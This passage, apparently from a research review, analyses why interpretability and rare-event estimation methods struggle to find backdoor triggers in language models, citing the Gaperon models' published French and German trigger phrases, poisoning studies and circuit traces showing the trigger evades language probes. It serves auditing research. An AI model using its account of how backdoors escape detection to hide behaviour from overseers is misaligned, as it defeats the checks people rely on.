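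The 2026 paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds worst-case ablations, using gradient ascent to search for the removals that change the output most within the limits set by g. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found that the model needs about 205 of its 9,972 active subcomponents at a typical token position. Random removals raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. Removals chosen by a search did more damage the longer the search ran. The KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model gives the same next-token probabilities as the original, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more, but add that complete robustness might not be desirable.

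A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reports that worst-case removal seemed important for finding which subcomponents really contribute to a given answer. According to the post, this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods.

However, the search only varies the removals, and the inputs are still ordinary text. It maximises an average over a batch of that text, so each input counts in proportion to its frequency, however damaging the removals are. If the batch contains no trigger, the search can't find the trigger's weights by removing them. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that weights have no effect on an input if they read from directions in which that input's activations are zero. This will often be true of weights that detect a trigger phrase when the input is ordinary text, so removing them changes nothing.

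Parameter decomposition has an advantage over the other methods because its subcomponents and a remainder must add up to the original weights, so the decomposition must include the weights that implement a backdoor. Those weights might be in the remainder, which the method always treats as removable, or in a subcomponent that looks unused. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues count one as active if its average importance is above one in a million. Most of the 28,940 inactive ones are probably spare capacity, but a subcomponent that the model fully needed on one token in ten million would also be counted as inactive.

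A rare mechanism could also share a subcomponent with a common one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of its input. They added a penalty to discourage it. Ignoring constant factors, a subcomponent that the model fully needs on n tokens of a batch adds n × log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. If one subcomponent does two jobs on 500 tokens each, splitting it in two lowers the penalty from about 9,967 to 8,969, or 10%. If one job covers 1,000 tokens and the other a single token, splitting lowers the penalty from about 9,979 to 9,968, or 0.1%. The penalty therefore gives very little incentive to separate a rare job from a common one, and none in a batch where the rare job never comes up.

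### Averages and worst cases

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Its benchmark pairs correct explanations with deliberately broken ones for ten systems, including a gas, a predator–prey population and a simulated microprocessor. The paper also includes six controlled cases in which the broken explanation is hard to tell from the correct one without the right intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy caught the broken explanation in two of the six. It compares only final outputs, so an explanation can get a perfect score while being wrong about the steps in between.

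Their own measure, Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six cases. It intervenes on several variables at once, compares the outcome with the explanation's prediction, and averages the size of the error. It also overwrites variables that the explanation leaves out and checks that nothing changes, which they call a faithfulness test. Without this test, it missed two of the six.

According to Méloux and colleagues, an earlier measure by Zennaro and colleagues takes the largest error (the supremum) over all interventions. The error for each intervention is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of outcomes. In bits, this divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

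A difference that occurs with frequency p affects these measures very differently. In the toy model, for example, half of the states have k = 1. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model just outputs m, and a wrong output counts as an error of 1.

| How the errors are combined | Error | Error at p = 0.00001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over states and contexts | p/2 | 0.000005 |
| Largest over states, with contexts left to chance | about p/2 | 0.000005 |
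| Average, with k and t both overwritten at random | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Largest over states and contexts | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows that the worst-case error reaches 1 only if setting the trigger is one of the interventions. If the trigger is part of the background, the measure compares an output that is always 0 with one that is 1 once in 100,000 runs. Those distributions are nearly identical, so even the largest error is tiny.

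The third row, Causal Abstraction Error, is an average, but it exposes the backdoor easily because the researcher chooses the distribution of interventions. For true-or-false variables, the faithfulness test picks random values. If the hypothesis leaves out both k and t, the test sets both to 1 in a quarter of cases, however rarely the trigger occurs. This works because the toy model has a variable that turns the trigger on. In a language model, the researcher would have to overwrite activations with noise, which is unlikely to resemble the activations that one particular phrase produces.

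The average can also stay low when an explanation fails badly on a few tests. Méloux and colleagues require a metric to score at most 0.10 on a correct explanation and at least 0.15 on a broken one. If a complete failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, an explanation that fails completely on 5% of tests and succeeds on the rest scores 0.05, well within the range for correct explanations.

A worst-case error is harder to estimate by sampling than an average, as Méloux and colleagues point out, because the largest error in a sample is only the largest that the researcher happened to find. A supremum over every possible activation would also include activations that no input produces, such as those behind the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe. The KL divergence of 40.2 that the search reached may partly reflect combinations of removals that are irrelevant to understanding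 the model. A researcher who wants a worst case therefore has to decide which contexts count.

### Where an interpretation holds

A middling average score can come from an interpretation that is slightly wrong everywhere, or from one that is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues use a procedure to distinguish these cases. They choose a task and a candidate location, then connect two inputs if swapping the activation between them gives the predicted output in both directions. Next, they look for a large group of inputs, called a bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

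The simplest example is GPT-2-small fine-tuned to compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each of the three conditions is true half the time. The procedure began with the crude hypothesis that one location in layer 7 stores the final answer, which had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. It then split the inputs by whether o₁ AND o₂ was true. Where o₁ AND o₂ is false, the answer equals o₃, so a location that stores only o₃ gives the same results as one that stores the answer. Where it is true, the answer is always True, so any swap between these inputs succeeds.

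An activation that carries only o₃ should score about 81%, close to the measured 78%. The base and source agree on o₁ AND o₂ in 10 of 16 pairs, and the swap then always gives the predicted answer. In the other 6 pairs, the swap gives that answer only when the source's o₃ is true, which is half the time, so the overall accuracy is 10/16 + 3/16. Li and colleagues then added o₁ AND o₂ to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to o₁ and o₂ themselves.

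In a test on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that a location in layer 15 stores the position of the relevant statement. It held when that statement was in one of the first three positions or the last, but failed for the six in the middle, and 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. A classifier that used only the position picked out a bucket of inputs with 90% accuracy on swaps, and one that used sparse-autoencoder features reached 98%.

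In the third test, Llama-3.1-8B recalled facts about cities, and the researchers looked for the part of its activation that stores a city's language. The part they found had an accuracy of 14.3% on new inputs. Swapping it worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but rarely elsewhere. It therefore does something consistent for two languages, although the average accuracy alone suggests that it is useless.

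The procedure would separate a trigger from ordinary inputs if enough triggered inputs were present, but a few might go unnoticed. One input that disagrees with all the others accounts for a fraction 2/n of the pairs in a bucket of n inputs, so under the 98% rule a bucket of 1,000 could contain ten such inputs. The search algorithm keeps adding inputs as long as the bucket stays above 98%, so it may well include them. Looking for them by inspecting the unconnected pairs inside each bucket would take little effort.

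The classifier doesn't extend the search to new kinds of input. Li and colleagues tested it on unseen inputs from the same distribution, and every input had to belong to a task they had specified in advance. It would put a triggered prompt in one of the buckets it uses for ordinary prompts, much as the classifier did in the eight-state version of the toy model.

### How one feature's effect varies

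Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied how the effects of individual features vary across contexts. They used sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features each, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature they selected, they found many prompts that activate it, removed it from each, and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token as a vector. If the feature always has the same effect, these vectors all point in the same direction.

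Hoang and colleagues compared features that the model uses to recall facts, such as a city's country, with features it uses to follow patterns in the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. In one task, removing nine pattern-following features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Yet of the 239 features selected across these tasks, only three had effects that pointed in a single direction. Three more had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and the other 159 fitted none of these categories. The researchers suggest that so few effects point in a single direction because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different words.

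The factual features had more orderly effects, but seldom simple ones. Depending on the type of autoencoder, between 14% and 36% of the features with enough data had effects that varied along a few directions. Only 25 of 10,632 features had effects that varied along a single direction. A feature's average effect will therefore usually describe few of the actual cases.

This is good evidence that ordinary contexts already change what a feature does, but the same analysis could easily miss a rare context. Suppose a feature pushes the output the same way in 999 prompts and exactly the opposite way in one that contains a trigger, much as k = 1 reverses the toy model's answer. One of the main statistics is the average similarity between pairs of effect vectors, where a pair's similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. In this example the average would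 be 0.996, and the feature would almost certainly count as having a single direction.

Hoang and colleagues' selection criteria would tend to exclude features that act only under a trigger. The researchers require each pattern-following feature to be active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, which rules out anything that activates rarely. Of the 19,382 factual features they selected, they set aside 8,750 (45%) that had a measurable effect on fewer than eight prompts. The threshold is reasonable because seven or fewer vectors are too few to reveal a shape. But a feature that fires on a single trigger phrase would never reach the threshold in a dataset without that phrase, and it might not be selected at all.

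## How many tests it takes to find a rare difference

A feature that fires on a trigger phrase might reach Hoang and colleagues' threshold if a researcher collected enough prompts. The number needed depends almost entirely on how rare the phrase is.

### The sampling bound

Suppose two states have different effects in a fraction p of contexts, and a researcher compares them in n contexts drawn independently at random. Each test misses the difference with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability

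(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of finding the difference, this has to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If the states differ in one context in 5,000 (p = 0.0002), the researcher needs about 15,000 tests. If they differ in one context in 100,000 (p = 0.00001), like the toy states (0, 0) and (0, 1), the researcher needs about 300,000. A researcher who stopped at 15,000 tests in the second case would miss the difference 86% of the time.

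If n tests find no difference, we can be 95% confident that the states differ in less than about 3/n of contexts, but we can't conclude that they are the same. Whether 3/n is small enough depends on how heavily people use the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, 300,000 tests could all miss a difference that appears in 25,000 messages a day.

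The counts so far are for one pair of states, but partitioning a thousand states involves 499,500 pairs. Running every state in the same contexts saves many runs. If a single trigger causes all the differences, the first context that contains it reveals all of them, so 15,000 contexts are still enough at p = 0.0002. That makes 15 million runs of the model. If each pair has its own separating contexts, a 95% chance of catching every difference takes up to about 81,000 contexts and 81 million runs.

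### A check on compiled transformers

Méloux and colleagues measured how many tests it takes to find a rare difference in networks whose algorithm they knew in advance. They used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Their program ranks each token by counting how many others are smaller, so the sequence 30, 10, 20 gets the ranks 2, 0, 1.

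They then wrote a wrong explanation that matches the program except when the first token is the smallest, where it gives that token the highest rank instead of rank 0. The first token is equally likely to have any rank in a random sequence of ℓ different tokens, so the explanation is wrong on a fraction p = 1/ℓ of sequences.

Méloux and colleagues compiled the program for nine sequence lengths ℓ between 2 and 15 and counted the interventions needed to detect the error 95% of the time. They calculated that it would take about 2.5ℓ, close to the 3ℓ from the formula above (3/p slightly overstates the number when p is this large). The measured numbers followed the prediction. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the number of tests depends on the rarity of the error and not on the depth or width of the network, though each test takes more computation on a larger network. The rarest error in the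 experiment occurred on one sequence in 15, but the argument uses only simple probability and should hold for much rarer ones.

The result depends on how the tests are chosen. The sequences were uniformly random, so a known share contained the triggering condition. If the researchers had drawn sequences from a dataset in which the first token is never the smallest, p would have been zero and no number of tests would have revealed the error. If they had suspected the first token and made it the smallest in half of the sequences, five tests would have been enough. The p in the formula is the frequency of the difference among the tests, which can be much higher or lower than its frequency when people use the model.

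### Separating continuations and combination locks

The theory of automata dealt with a simpler version of this problem in the 1950s. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time. Each symbol moves it to a new state, and each state has an output, such as "open" or "closed". John Myhill and Anil Nerode counted two states as the same only if the machine gives the same output from both after every possible continuation, meaning every further string of symbols. This is the strict reading of "same effect", with continuations as the contexts, so two states are different if even one continuation leads to different outputs.

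Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) showed how hard such a continuation can be to find. Some of his machines work like combination locks. For example, a lock with the code 7-3-9-1 might move forward one state for each correct digit and return to the start after a wrong one. Of the thousand possible three-digit continuations, only 3-9-1 separates the starting state from the state after a correct 7, because it opens the lock only from the second. Trying three-digit continuations at random takes about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it, as the bound gives for p = 0.001. Each digit added to the code adds one state to the machine and makes the search ten times longer, so the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of states.

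The difficulty comes from having to test the lock from outside. Someone with a diagram of its states can read off the code. An efficient procedure can also find all the truly different states from the diagram by splitting groups of states step by step, much as Shalizi and Crutchfield's procedure splits groups of histories. With N states, it finishes in fewer than N rounds. Researchers studying a neural network have all of its weights, but not a list of its states and where each one leads. That list would be far too long to write out, so in practice they often have to test the network much as one would test the lock.

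A backdoor trigger works like the code. Suppose a trigger consists of three particular tokens at the end of a prompt and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are

50,000³ = 125,000,000,000,000

possible endings. At a million prompts per second, trying them all would take almost four years. For a nine-token trigger, like the one in Gaperon-8B, the number of possibilities is about 2 × 10⁴².

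Knowing something about the trigger helps much more than a faster computer. If the tester correctly guesses that the trigger is three words from a list of 10,000 Latin words, there are a trillion combinations, and trying them all at the same speed takes less than 12 days.

If a lock clicked after each correct digit, a tester could find a four-digit code one digit at a time, in at most 40 tries instead of up to 10,000. Most methods that improve on random sampling need a similar signal of partial progress from the network.

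### When two networks agree on every test

Without such a sign, a better analysis of the same results can't help. A plain model that always outputs m, ignoring both k and the trigger, gives the same output as the toy model for all four states when the trigger is absent. A procedure that learns its partition from these results must therefore return the same partition for both models. The correct partition has two cells for the plain model and four for the toy model, so the procedure gets at least one of them wrong.

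This still holds when the trigger can occur in the tests but rarely does. Suppose the procedure uses 15,000 random tests, and the probability p that a test contains the trigger is 0.00001. In 86% of cases no test contains the trigger, so the two models give identical data and the procedure can be right about at most one of them. In the other 14% it could be right about both. Its chances of being right about each model therefore add up to at most 1.14. If it is right about the plain model 95% of the time, it detects the difference in the toy model at most 19% of the time.

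This is a case of what Méloux and colleagues call equifinality, when distinct mechanisms can't be told apart by observation. They use the term for methods based only on observing a system's natural behaviour, and recommend interventions as the remedy. Interventions help when they include one that separates the mechanisms. If two networks respond identically to every intervention tried, a researcher still can't tell them apart.

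Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that effects change smoothly from one activation to the next or that the simpler explanation is right. Both assumptions are reasonable for a network that nobody has tampered with. In an audit for backdoors, though, assuming the simpler explanation is right comes close to assuming there is no backdoor, because a network without one is simpler.

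The two networks have different weights, so the argument doesn't apply to methods that read the weights directly. Those methods must instead assume a connection between features of the weights and behaviour that nobody has observed. Testing is also limited in theory, because under standard cryptographic assumptions there are some planted triggers that no efficient test can find.

### Searching for the rare input

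If two states differ on one context in a million, a guided search can find the difference in fewer than a million tests. The fraction p is the probability that a random context gives the two states different outputs, so methods for estimating the probability of rare events could in principle be used here.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined low-probability estimation as the problem of estimating how often a model's output has a given property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by sampling. They tested four methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They picked tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and obtained the true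 frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have missed the event.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a new distribution Q that makes the rare event more likely than it is under the original distribution P, and corrects for this by counting each success as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. If an input is a thousand times as common under Q as under P, each success on it counts as 1/1000. The expected value of the average equals the event's probability under P, as long as Q can produce every input that causes the event.

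Wu and Hilton chose Q using gradients, which estimate how much replacing one token would raise the model's score for the target token. Their simpler method scores each position of the input separately. The second replaces one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the score, so it can find effects that need two particular tokens together. The simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones. Both beat the two methods that don't search for inputs.

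These methods assume that an input close to the right one already raises the score a little. If a trigger has three tokens and none of them affects the score without the other two, replacing one token at a time won't change the score until the last token is in place. Wu and Hilton point out that estimating a behaviour's probability by importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the behaviour. Their extreme example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed to be impractical to reverse, so no feasible search will find an input with a given hash.

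Even without such a design, guided search often fails on the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs and found that the two search methods frequently estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. An estimator can do this and still be right on average. For an event with probability one in a billion, it could return one in a million on one run in a thousand and zero on all the others.

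The zeros were less visible in the 2024 results because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which raised the zeros to a small positive number. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice, since they are what the method is supposed to find. An auditor who got a zero could not tell whether the event was rare or impossible.

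When guided search succeeds, it yields examples of the rare event as well as a probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they are like, and calls the field "still in its infancy". Correcting a partition requires exploration, because splitting a cell requires an actual context in which its states differ.

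### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to many answers. A context that separates two states may therefore show the difference in only some of them. If the difference appears in a fraction r of answers and the researcher samples one answer per context, each test succeeds with probability p × r, where p is the probability that a context separates the states. The number of tests needed then rises from 3/p to 3/(pr).

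The fraction r can be small in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling over answers. They steer the model's activations to make a less safe version, sample answers from it, and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't require a second model. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and use the model's activations to group the partial answers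 by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. They then copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups, and good grouping makes it more precise.

Both methods hold the prompt fixed, so they help when r is small but not when p is small. On a prompt without the trigger, they would accurately estimate how rarely the model misbehaves. That estimate could be very reassuring, but it would not show how the model behaves when the trigger is present. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the result for one prompt isn't a good guide even to similar prompts.

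### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

A researcher who can't find the rare input can try to calculate how often it occurs. In the hash example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone can work out how often one would turn up by treating the hash function as random.

Wu and Hilton used a method called quadratic logit decomposition to estimate how often a model would choose a rare target token. It collects activations from just before the model's output and splits each into a part that pushes toward the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 samples become about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would make the model choose the target. The method assumes the two parts are independent, so any first part could have occurred with any remainder.

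The assumption is only roughly true, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method's estimates are too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. If one activation in ten reaches some score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million, but a thousand activations per stage are enough to estimate it. Each stage discards the low-scoring activations, copies the rest, and moves the copies around while keeping them plausible under a model of ordinary activations.

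Their estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from quadratic logit decomposition, but more scattered. When they scored overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better on the one- and four-layer models and equally well on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour might well prefer it for that reason.

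Neither method seems well suited to a planted trigger. Both start from activations on ordinary inputs, so if only the trigger phrase sets off the backdoor, the samples don't contain the backdoor's contribution, and recombining them won't produce it. Parulekar and Liu's method can move beyond the samples, but the probability it assigns to activations there depends on the shape of a curve fitted to ordinary activations, which is unrelated to how often people type the phrase. They also warn that the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text, as may the constructed activations behind parasite features. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and don't claim to certify a model as safe.

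*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) calculates the approximate distribution of activations layer by layer instead of drawing samples, and can outperform sampling on rare events. The method applies to simple networks with random weights and random inputs, whereas a network trained to contain a backdoor is far from random.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from prompts instead of activations. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability e, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be well above zero even if the behaviour never appeared in a small test. They then forecast the highest e among a much larger set of prompts. Let ψ = −log(−log e). Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that the value of ψ exceeded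 by one prompt in n rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

Jones and colleagues used this to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 that sought instructions for making dangerous substances, starting from test sets of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This is useful for behaviour that gets steadily more likely as prompts get more effective. The method requires the test prompts and the later ones to come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues state, and the ten riskiest test prompts to lie on the same line as the prompts that matter.

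A rare trigger can make a forecast based on ordinary prompts far too low. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that raises the elicitation probability to 0.99, while extrapolating from ordinary prompts predicts a probability of only 0.01 for the riskiest prompt in 100,000. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of not containing the phrase, in which case the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 100. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, point out that rare events need not be extreme ones. One of their examples is a yes-or-no variable that almost always has the same value. Whether a prompt contains a trigger phrase is such a variable, so results on prompts without the phrase don't provide a trend that can be extrapolated to prompts with it.

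Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with searching directly for prompts that cause the behaviour. A search can find behaviour too rare to matter, and it can miss behaviour by looking at the wrong kind of prompt or getting stuck. Jones and colleagues suggest weighing the two methods against each other because they rest on different assumptions.

Wu and Hilton propose choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet, then estimating how often the model fails catastrophically. This avoids the worst case, where p is zero and no method can work. But a wide distribution gives each input little probability. If every token is drawn uniformly from 50,000, a given three-token trigger appears at the end of a prompt with probability 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 125,000 times less likely than the rarest event in their benchmark.

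## Backdoor triggers

Searching for an unknown trigger can be hopeless, but the developers of the Gaperon models published their trigger phrase. Anyone can download the models, which have 1, 8 or 24 billion parameters, and record their activations on prompts that contain the phrase. Researchers can then check where a partition learned without the phrase places those activations.

### How the Gaperon triggers work

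*Gaperon* (2025) describes language models trained to switch to French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The developers added 25,600 samples for each trigger to the training data. In a typical sample, an English passage is followed by the trigger and then continues in French or German. Trigger tokens make up about one in two million of the 24B model's training tokens, yet the phrases switch its output to French 99.3% of the time and to German 99.0% of the time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of samples needed to poison a model is nearly constant. Its experiments include an English-to-German switch in the Pythia models.

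Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through Gaperon-8B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. They replaced the trigger tokens with noise, patched in activations from the intact prompt, and found three stages:

1. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions, gather the phrase into its last token in layers 3 to 7. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contribute 20% to 25%.
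2. The signal stays at that last token through the middle layers. Overwriting this one position at any layer stops the switch. From layer 28 onward, overwriting the other eight trigger tokens does almost nothing.
3. The MLP of the last layer, the part that processes each position separately, turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Attention in layer 17 seems to contribute another 22%, but this varies so much between prompts that Kulumba and colleagues could not determine what it does. The noise made the model produce things like repeated characters and code fragments in six of the ten cases they inspected. To check whether the noise distorted the results, they replaced the trigger with common English words and found the same three stages.

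The trigger partly works through attention heads that the model also uses for the language of ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads of all three models in two ways. The first ranking measured how much each head helps the model distinguish the real trigger from fake Latin phrases of the same length. The second measured how much each head carries information about the language of the text in prompts without triggers. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, far more than expected by chance, which would give almost no overlap. These heads also respond to Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, so they are probably ordinary language heads.

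The two studies partly disagree. In the 8B model, several of the shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found no single component there that adds to the signal. The studies used different baselines and measured different outputs, which may explain the disagreement.

### What language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classify ordinary French correctly at every layer, but on triggered prompts they give French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The probability returns to about 1 only at the last layer. Overwriting the activation at the last position in the middle and late layers still stops the French output, so that activation is necessary for the output even though the probes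 classify it as English.

Kulumba and colleagues say the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural language direction. Orthogonal directions are at right angles, so a change along one doesn't affect a measurement along the other. The evidence for this geometric claim is weaker than the evidence that the signal matters. They define the language direction as the average difference between French and English activations, but in layers 16 to 29 the differences for the 30 sentence pairs don't point in a consistent direction, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. They acknowledge this and rely on the probes and the overwriting experiments instead. A safer conclusion is that the signal lies somewhere that probes trained on ordinary French don't cover.

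This error comes from the probe's observational partition, not from grouping activations by effect. An effect-based partition would classify the triggered state correctly if a researcher tested it, since copying the last-token state from layer 15 of a triggered prompt into a garbled one restores most of the preference for French at the next token. One such test would be enough, but a researcher without the trigger phrase has to extrapolate from ordinary states. Grouping the triggered state with the ordinary states it resembles in language would put it with the English ones.

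The problem is different in the early layers, where the heads have not yet gathered the phrase. When Kulumba and colleagues restored only the last token's activation at layer 3, they recovered 1% of the effect if noise had replaced the other trigger tokens and 47% if English words had, so much of the trigger is still in the context at that layer. The phrase is largely in the context before layer 3 and in the state after layer 7, which means a researcher looking for it needs an unusual context in early layers and an unusual state in later ones.

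### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A detector is a feature that fires whenever the trigger is present. A causal handle is a feature whose removal stops the triggered behaviour or whose activation produces it. The two need not be the same feature. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B.

Sparse autoencoders were trained on activations from three sites in a layer: the attention head outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream. Each was trained on 4 billion tokens. In one version about 0.02% of the training data contained a trigger, in another about 1%, and in a third none.

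To find detectors, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 ordinary training documents. The translation requests help to rule out features that respond to any change of language. They scored each feature by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts. A score of 1 means the feature fires on every triggered prompt and nowhere else.

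They then tested up to ten of the highest-scoring features by steering and ablation. For steering, they added a feature's direction to 100 English prompts without a trigger and counted how often the model continued in French or German. For ablation, they replaced the activation on triggered prompts with the dictionary's approximation, then removed the selected features from it and measured how far the switching rate fell. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, using dictionaries trained with 1% triggered text.

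| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Switching after steering | Fall after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Every site has a perfect detector, but intervening on features changes the behavior only in the residual stream. This fits the circuit, because the residual stream carries the signal to the last layer regardless of what any single attention or MLP output adds at layer 15. The German features affect the behavior only when they are removed. The numbers in a row can come from different dictionaries, but one dictionary produced nearly the full effect in the French residual row. Removing its features lowered the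 French rate from 82% to 3%, and steering with one of them produced French on 89% of prompts.

Ablating features that detect a trigger poorly can still suppress the backdoor. In layer 12 of the 1B model, with dictionaries trained on 0.02% triggered text, the best F1 for German was only 0.25, yet ablation lowered the rate of German output by as much as 86 points. At the last layer of the 8B model, both detection and ablation failed. The best French feature there fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on such prompts. Ablating the selected features raised the rate of French output from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that by this layer the signal has become ordinary French output, so the features reflect a language switch that has already happened.

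Grouping states by whether a single feature fires can also merge the French and German triggers, even though they lead to different languages. In the dictionary just described, the same feature was the best detector of both phrases, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Antoun and colleagues compared each phrase with translation requests and ordinary text but not with the other phrase, so a feature that fires on both can still score almost perfectly. The dictionary as a whole keeps the difference, because its approximation still led to French on 82% of French-triggered prompts and to German on 92% of German-triggered ones. The two phrases shared a best detector in 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare in the 8B model, and never in the 1B model.

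### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

Antoun and colleagues intended the trigger-free dictionaries to resemble an audit in which the analyst suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger phrase. The next table compares all three training conditions in the 8B model. Each entry is the best result in its group.

| Triggered training data | Layer | French F1 | French steering | French ablation | German F1 | German steering | German ablation |
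| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 15 | 0.82 | 91% | no valid test | 0.91 | 93% | no valid test |
| 0.02% | 15 | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| 1% | 15 | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| none | 26 | 0.17 | not given | 36 points | not given | not given | 53 points |
| 0.02% | 26 | 0.30 | 5% | 6 points | 0.27 | 0% | 62 points |
| 1% | 26 | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points | 0.74 | 1% | 73 points |

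At layer 15, some features of the trigger-free dictionaries detect the phrase fairly well, even though it never appeared in their training data, and some residual-stream features can make the model write French or German on more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

The steering results don't show that the trigger works through those features, since many things can make a model write French. Ablation would test this, but only if the dictionary's approximation preserves the language switch, because otherwise removing features can't show which ones the trigger needed. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched languages on at least half of the triggered prompts with the complete approximation in place. With the dictionaries that steered best, the rate fell to 16% for French and 0% for German before they removed any features.

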